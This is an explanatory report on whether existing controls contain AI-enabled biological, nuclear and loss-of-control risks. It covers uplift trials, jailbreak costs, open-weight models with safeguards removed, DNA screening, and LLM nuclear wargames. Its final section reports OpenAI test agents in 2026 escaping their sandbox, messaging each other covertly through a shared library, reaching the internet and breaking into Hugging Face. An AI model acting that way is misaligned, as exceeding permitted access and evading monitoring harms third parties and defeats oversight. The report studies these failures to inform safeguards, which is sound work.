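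METR received extensive private data to review another part of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The public could not have learned this from Anthropic's own conclusions. However, outsiders cannot fully check METR's work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot from METR's related report on the pace of Anthropic's research. He argued that the details could help others develop AI faster.

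A checker with the power to refuse a safety case would also need criteria for doing so. Feakins and colleagues say the lack of agreed safety requirements is one of the biggest obstacles to AI safety cases. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, so the companies may help write the rules for judging their own cases. OpenAI has proposed shared capability thresholds, but the Greek news site InfoCom reports that the proposal does not settle how anyone would enforce them. The thresholds would depend partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code.

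## Would existing controls stop someone using AI to make a dangerous pathogen?

An engineered pathogen is a virus or bacterium that someone has built or altered in a laboratory. A person who wanted to cause an outbreak with one would have to get through four stages. AI could help with some of them, and different organisations run the controls at each:

| Stage | What the person has to do | Existing controls |
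|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose a pathogen and learn how to work with it | AI developers' refusal training, filters and account monitoring |
| Materials | Obtain DNA and equipment | Suppliers' checks on DNA orders and customers |
| Laboratory work | Produce the pathogen and correct mistakes | Laboratory oversight, plus the AI developers' controls if the person keeps asking a model for help |
| Release | Expose people to it | Police and intelligence work |

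All of these controls work by prevention, and none of them limits an outbreak that has already begun.

An attacker has to get through every stage, so a control that works at any one of them can prevent the outbreak. But some people face fewer controls than others. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government biological weapons researcher with access to highly secure laboratories, was solely responsible, according to the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). Someone in his position needs neither a chatbot nor a supplier, so laboratory oversight is nearly the only control that could stop them. Much of the research on AI and biology is about novices, who face all of the controls.

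### How capable developers think their models are

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's models, explains the two capability thresholds the company uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

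Treating a model as CB-1 is partly a precaution. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. A company can reach that conclusion without having seen a novice succeed. But once Anthropic has reached it, its safety case for known weapons can no longer rely on the model being unable to help, and Anthropic has to show that its safeguards work.

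For novel weapons, Anthropic still argues that its models are not capable enough, but in its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, it calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". According to the card, Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic released the next model in two forms with different levels of protection. The general version, Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

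The outside reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1, the other version, probably falls short of CB-2, but they think the evidence is thin. Anthropic relied heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources. This could make the model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error when the aim is to show that a model cannot do something. Anthropic also disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although it gave outsiders a similar version to test for other risks.

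### What happened when novices tried

Language models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Hindustan Times reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test and the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who used language models scored only 28%, so they apparently missed much of the information the models could provide.

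The best evidence about physical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers split 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

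Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The people with AI often got further before they failed. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

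Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

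The lack of a significant difference in the main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, at the completion rate they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

The trial also could not measure how many people would try to make a pathogen. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people try each year and one in 10,000 succeeds, which is one success per century on average. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, that becomes one every 71 years, or one every 38 years at the top of the interval. If AI also leads ten times as many people to try, even the 1.4-fold increase would mean a success about every seven years.

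A real attacker's work would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. Hong and colleagues tested the tasks separately and did not require participants to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier. But participants could not study between sessions or ask another person for help. The researchers warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

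### Newer models and trained users

Some readers took the trial as evidence that written advice cannot replace practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, an American think tank. They went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

One task required people to choose the right materials and method before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on step could have been as high as 41%.

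The models had often given wrong advice, but the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better. This is good reason to expect more uplift from current models, but only another trial could establish how much, because a novice with correct instructions can still fail in the lab.

The trial is even weaker evidence about trained users, who are better at recognising a wrong answer and asking a useful follow-up question. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents could choose the next experiment in 20 real cases from drug discovery and genomics. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

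However, Reilly and colleagues report that one-sentence hints showed the models had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist might be able to supply such hints, but a novice would not know what to suggest. The results are only indirect evidence, because each model attempted each case only once and no case involved weapons. But they suggest that a model could give a novice little help and still be valuable to a small team of experts, the kind of group Anthropic was concerned about in June.

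### Is practical skill still the main barrier?

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus microbiology professor at the University of Michigan, thinks unleashing a deadly agent is much harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. An experimenter has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, which, according to Hindustan Times, nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

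Terrorism researchers have a different reason for doubt. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds limited evidence that AI significantly increases terrorists' operational capability, and argues terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

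The historical record supports existing controls. *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, an article in Homeland Security Newswire, says that terrorists produced only crude, low-lethality weapons in the decades after the September 11 attacks, despite constant official alarm about weapons of mass destruction. But it also says that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier groups could not.

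War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI tools already outperform experts at some design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. It also argues that these tools cannot invent a virus from nothing, and that anyone who wants to produce one still needs vital parts of the biology supply chain.

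The sceptics are right that practical difficulty has protected people so far, and it probably still stops most novices. But it is a poor basis for a safety case because nobody maintains it or tests its strength. Better advice and more automated laboratory equipment could weaken it without anyone noticing. The participants' notebooks are also some evidence that people had overestimated how much of the difficulty was practical.

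### Safeguards on closed models

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism. In a pre-mortem, people assume a disaster has happened and work out what could have led to it. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, explains the results in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. Casper and his co-authors count a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws already use these thresholds, among others.

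Casper expects such an event to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's systems. He thinks credible risks could arise within months or a couple of years, if they do not exist already. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks than about cyberattacks, because there is less public research on them and no major incident has happened.

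Casper considers the full set of safeguards for closed models strong but imperfect. Developers can remove hazardous biology from the training data, train the model extensively to resist deceptive requests, monitor whole conversations as well as single answers, and restrict users who keep asking about biological hazards. He says there is no known attack on a system that does all of this to the highest current standard.

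The last of these safeguards addresses a weakness of filters, which may fail to flag a dangerous series of questions when each question seems harmless on its own. War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases show that Anthropic can identify some suspicious users, but not how many it misses.

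Casper's assessment also applies only to companies that use the full set of safeguards, and only to the harms those safeguards cover. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that in November the US Government Accountability Office got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks. Its examples, bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, show that developers' protection against some non-biological attacks is weak, but not that the biology filters failed.

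FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, found that safeguards vary greatly between companies and between types of harm. In its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it warns that someone who cannot get past one model's safeguards may try another. Strong safeguards on one model therefore protect the public much less if a similarly capable model has weak ones.

### Open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can trivially disable the filters around it, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and can undo its refusal training by training it further.

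Casper estimates that this further training would cost at most a few thousand dollars. Most people would not have to do it themselves. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), he counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered to remove their safeguards. In the Harvard Gazette interview a year later, he put the number at 15,000. Many of these models may be too weak to help with biology, so the counts are better evidence of how readily people remove safeguards than of how many dangerous models exist.

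Developers can make an open-weight model harder to misuse by leaving hazardous material out of its training data. Removing the model's refusal training then cannot expose that material. Casper said in 2025 that this made models about ten times as resistant to tampering. But the best techniques withstood only a few dozen, or perhaps a couple of hundred, steps of training intended to defeat them, and a determined user can run more.

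Casper estimates that open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones. If this holds for biology, some open-weight models may already have the capabilities that led the large companies to strengthen their safeguards in 2025. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should assess what a well-resourced user could get out of an open-weight model after altering it. It also recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. Developers need to take these precautions before release because they cannot recall the weights afterwards.

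### Screening DNA orders

A supplier of synthetic DNA can stop an order no matter which AI model, if any, the customer used. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Jason Gammack, who works for one of these suppliers, calls the existing arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Companies that screen pay for it themselves and sometimes turn away business, which a less careful competitor can then take. Gammack also warns that AI can help redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the database. The two controls are therefore not completely independent, because AI could weaken screening as well as help with planning.

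The US government replaced its earlier DNA screening framework with a stricter policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people who receive federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. NIST will also try to defeat the screening instead of relying on the companies' assurances.

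The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. They must not run any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover private buyers. That exclusion is a serious gap because someone planning an attack is unlikely to use federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private buyers may decide to screen everyone, but those that serve only private buyers have little reason to. NTI also points out that a future administration could change the policy.

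Congress could close much of the gap by requiring gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to impose this requirement, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A buyer could still use a foreign supplier that does not screen. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread in practice if foreign companies have to follow them to sell in the United States.

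### Which assurance methods help

Probabilistic risk assessment depends on failure rates, and there is no record of AI-assisted outbreaks from which to estimate them. An intelligent attacker also makes it harder to combine the rates analysts do have. Suppose, for illustration, that a closed model's safeguards stop 95% of attackers and DNA screening stops 90% of the rest. If the two controls are independent, one attacker in 200 gets past both. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model avoids the closed model's safeguards and has a one-in-ten chance of getting past DNA screening. An attacker who also finds a supplier that does not screen avoids both controls.

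The event tree behind such a calculation is still useful, because it shows which routes bypass each control. A pre-mortem can do the same without putting a number on the risk. Neither method can show that the analysts have thought of every route.

Developers could also define a design basis threat for their safeguards, as security engineers do for buildings. A company might say that its controls should stop a biology graduate with a modest budget and a year to work. It could then test them with a red team that has the same training, budget and time. Anthropic's thresholds partly define such a threat, since they distinguish people with basic training from well-resourced teams. But they describe how much help the model could give and don't specify how much effort its safeguards must withstand.

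FAR.AI measures that effort more directly by estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different harmful questions. When its automated search finds none, it reports a lower bound on the cost. A cost estimate is more useful against an adversary than a miss rate on a fixed set of questions, because developers can compare it with what an attacker might spend. But the bound applies only to FAR.AI's search method, and an attacker with a better method might spend less.

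Uplift trials are the most direct test of whether a model makes an attacker more capable. They need to include current models, trained participants and larger groups, and researchers would have to repeat them often. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial, and the results came out six months after it ended.

Existing controls would probably stop most novices who rely on a well-protected closed model, partly because the laboratory work is still hard. They are much less likely to stop a small trained team that uses an altered open-weight model and buys DNA from a supplier that does not screen orders. No AI company can rule this out in its safety case, because it does not control competitors' models or DNA sales. In the United States, requiring suppliers to screen every DNA order would do more to prevent this than adding another filter to a model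 that already has good ones.

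## Would existing controls keep AI from contributing to nuclear misuse?

AI could contribute to nuclear misuse in several very different ways. A chatbot might help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. A nuclear-armed government might rely on AI when deciding whether to use its weapons. An AI system might also attack, or help a person attack, a nuclear plant or the networks that warn of incoming missiles. A developer's filter may stop someone from using a chatbot to build a weapon, but it doesn't prevent a general from trusting a bad AI recommendation.

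### Help with building a weapon

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Countries make it in large industrial plants that take years to build and are hard to hide, and IAEA inspectors check the stocks of most countries that have promised not to build weapons. Without fissile material, even someone with perfect instructions can't build a nuclear weapon. Biological weapons are different because a virus can multiply from a tiny sample.

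AI advice is therefore likely to be most helpful to those who already have nuclear material or the industry to make it. A government with a civil nuclear programme could use a capable model to supplement its engineers, and could avoid developers' filters by running an open-weight model.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon, but the material is easier to get because hospitals and factories use it. Protection depends mainly on licensing and guarding these radioactive sources.

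AI companies have trouble testing what their models reveal about nuclear weapons, because most of their staff are not legally allowed to see the classified information needed to judge the answers. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The NNSA began red-teaming Claude in April 2024, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

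About a year later, they began to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, they did this without exchanging secrets. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with the company's staff, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To avoid handing over users' conversations, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts from the NNSA's examples, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores, and Anthropic used the agency's comments to improve the next version.

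In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were weapons prompts, so if there were 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, by the rule of three.

Even a much lower false-alarm rate could overwhelm the staff who review alerts, because almost all real conversations are harmless. Suppose one nuclear-related conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would see about 100 false alarms for every dangerous conversation.

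The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on real conversations, flagging people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This test was more realistic than the one with artificial prompts, but Anthropic does not report how many attempts the red-teamers made.

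In 2025, the classifier was an experiment that monitored only some of Claude's traffic. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers, but they do not have to adopt it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer covers nuclear risks, so it does not require the company to keep the classifier. Still, a filter that misses 5% of dangerous requests is less worrying for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, because the people it misses would also have to obtain fissile material.

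### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that China's summary of the meeting echoed the White House's statement. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some form of this promise. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

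A promise of human control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons still allows AI in every earlier step, such as detecting a launch or drawing up the options. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, although all four had promised human control over nuclear use.

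The United States seems to have objected more to international regulation than to human control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the vote to the US position on another resolution on military AI, which the American delegation called a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

Xi and President Donald Trump returned to the subject in 2026. In their summaries of the September meeting, China said that AI must stay under human control, and the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither comes with enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

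Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

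The promises also leave "human control" undefined. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to agree on a definition, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. Even with a definition, outsiders could not easily check compliance, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not what software an officer consults before recommending a launch.

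### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play or advise national leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

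In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Players had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally, the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

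At least one side crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening strategic strikes, which are aimed at the enemy's homeland. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games in which it crossed the tactical threshold | Games in which it reached strategic threats | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
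|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In both of its cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear escalation, and the accident rule raised it to full nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war in its single case. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

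GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. But a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines could have concluded that it was reliably cautious.

Jensen and colleagues, at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, found a much lower rate of nuclear use when they asked models single questions. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Depending on the model, 8% to 22% of answers recommended threatening to use them.

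Part of the gap comes from how the researchers count. The two players in Payne's games made an average of about 31 decisions per game between them, and a game counted if even one was nuclear. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear, about 47% of games would include at least one. Payne's count may also include games in which nobody fired a weapon, because a strategic threat ranks above tactical use on his scale.

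The results also depend on details that should not matter, such as language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. Instructing it to reason only in English raised the English figure to 93%. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

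These games are weak evidence about what governments would do. Touchent's prompt did not mention civilians and said that the leadership expected to win, and nobody playing any of the games could die. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide data about language models, not about people. They also think the models' aggression is unsurprising. Published work on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The private discussions in which officials express doubts rarely become training data.

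The experiments are better evidence that the models would be unreliable advisers. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would see one answer and its rationale, with no sign that the next run might contradict it.

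### When human control may not work

Keeping a "human in the loop" means a person has to approve an action before a machine carries it out. This safeguard works only if the person can recognise a bad recommendation and is willing to reject it. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) warn about automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow a computer's output. They think language models may make this bias worse, because people can mistake fluent output for careful judgement.

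In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He could overrule the computer because that expectation did not depend on it. An AI system that merged satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment might leave an officer in his position with nothing to check it against.

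Suppose a warning system produces ten false alarms over several decades. An officer who examines the original data catches nine of them, while one who sees only the computer's high-confidence conclusion catches three. A human is in the loop in both cases, but the number of false alarms that reach the country's leader rises from one to seven.

Time pressure makes independent checking harder. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. After officers detect and assess the launch, the leader may have only minutes to decide. Officers may have no time to record their own judgement before they see the machine's output.

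A government could reduce the pressure by deciding never to launch based only on a warning. It would then have time to check whether an attack was real, though it would need to be confident that enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. This policy would protect against errors by people and older computers as well as by AI.

General-purpose models are already close to this kind of work. Erskine and Miller report that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed in late 2024 to supply models for American defence or national security work. This does not mean that any of the models advises on nuclear use. But Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that such models should have to meet the same established risk thresholds as other defence systems. A model that gives contradictory answers to the same question would be unlikely to meet them.

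### Attacks on plants and warning systems

The strongest protections against a cyberattack on a nuclear plant are in the plant. Operators generally keep reactor shutdown and cooling systems off the internet, and some plants send data out through links that physically cannot carry data back in. Some safety equipment is analogue or hard-wired, so an attacker cannot reprogram it remotely. Guards and access checks make it harder for someone to carry an attack inside. If these protections fail, the containment structure and off-site emergency plans can still limit the harm.

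Malicious software can damage a nuclear facility that is not connected to the internet. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at one such facility, an Iranian enrichment plant, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. AI could help more people write programs like it, but they would still have to get the program into the facility.

AI protections, such as refusal training and filters for cyberattack requests, may reduce the number of attackers. But they do not cover open-weight models, whereas the plant's protections work no matter which model the attacker uses.

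Outsiders know much less about the defences of military warning and command networks. The United States detects missiles with both satellites and ground radar, so an attacker would have to deceive two kinds of sensor to fake a convincing launch. But an intruder could cause a crisis without faking a launch. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The AI might have malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, but the targeted country might not be able to distinguish this from a deliberate attack.

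Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants an explicit ban on autonomous attacks against those systems. Both proposals could reduce deliberate risk-taking, but neither would stop an agent that had already escaped its operators' control.

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September could limit the harm in that case by letting one government quickly tell the other that it had not ordered the attack, though the other would have to believe the message. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

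### How much of the protection comes from AI controls?

Building a nuclear weapon is the best-protected route to nuclear misuse, but AI controls provide little of that protection. If every developer switched off its nuclear filters, a terrorist group would still have no fissile material. The filters are more useful against radiological weapons, because the material is easier to get, but companies give these weapons little attention in their frameworks.

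Nuclear plants also have strong protection that does not depend on AI developers. The defences of military command networks are harder to judge because governments keep them secret.

Decisions to use nuclear weapons have the weakest protection against AI errors. Human control depends on promises that nobody can verify, and a launch that a person approves on bad AI advice would not break them. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so no existing control can limit the harm after launch as a containment building can after a reactor accident. AI developers could test their models for consistency and refuse to supply them for nuclear planning, but only governments can decide how much their officers rely on AI and how long those officers have to question its advice.

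## What happened when AI agents escaped their developers' limits in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not told them to do this, and it did not connect them to the attack until a week after it ended. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have published long accounts, so people can compare the safeguards OpenAI relied on with what its agents did.

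### Degrees of loss of control

People use "loss of control" for anything from an agent that ignores an instruction to human extinction. To separate these, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) drew 12 scenarios from 130 earlier works and compared them by severity and persistence. Severity means how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence means how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Apollo distinguishes three degrees:

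- **Deviation:** The event causes some harm or inconvenience, but falls short of the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
- **Bounded loss of control:** The event causes great damage. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** The event is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Some other definitions cover only cases with no clear way to regain control. The Hugging Face incident would not meet them, because both companies regained control of their systems. It was probably a deviation on Apollo's scale. The agents took passwords, code and a limited amount of data, and Hugging Face shut them out about two days after they first got in.

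However, Apollo's scale grades an event by its outcome, and an event with a mild outcome may have come close to a worse one. A deviation can be a precursor to a serious accident, as at a nuclear plant, so how the controls failed matters more than the damage.

### The test and its boundaries

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent has to use a specified flaw in a practice program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, which proves that the attack worked.

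According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can also use. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattack requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied on other boundaries to keep the test contained:

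| Boundary | What OpenAI intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Agents use only the named flaw | Agents discussed this limit at length and looked for ways around it |
| Separation between agents | Each agent works alone | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages |
| Sandbox | An agent's code stays inside its own container | By July 9, two agents had taken control of the virtual machine around theirs |
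| Network controls | Agents cannot reach the internet | The controls blocked a direct attempt, but agents found an indirect route |
| Monitoring | Staff learn of suspicious activity and stop it | Staff received alerts before the attack but let the tests continue or restarted them |

OpenAI gave agents access to an internal library of software packages so that they could get the extra software they sometimes needed without downloading it from the internet. Many agents shared this library, and they found ways to leave messages for one another in it. They also used flaws in it to reach the internet. Two safeguards, the network controls and the separation of agents from one another, therefore failed through the same service, which is a common-cause failure.

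### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began well before the July test, during much more ordinary work. On May 8, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent the impossible task of completing a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried, without success, to get internet access through the software library. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the library asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply.

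By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the library. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw one agent using the message board and others getting online without permission.

On June 27, a security tool detected unusual scanning of the research network. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the library as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. By then, agents had held administrator access to the library for a day.

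The agents' activity overloaded the library on July 4, and it went down. This time the responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the library offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they knew about and told its developer. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand that the agents were communicating, or how much that mattered. The company resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and just after midnight on July 8 agents got back onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw.

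Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The June 27 alert is the clearest example of a warning it failed to act on. The monitor worked and staff identified the right test, but they did not stop it, though they could have. Mylius's hazard analysis had included the possibility that nobody would give the shutdown command.

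### The attack on Hugging Face

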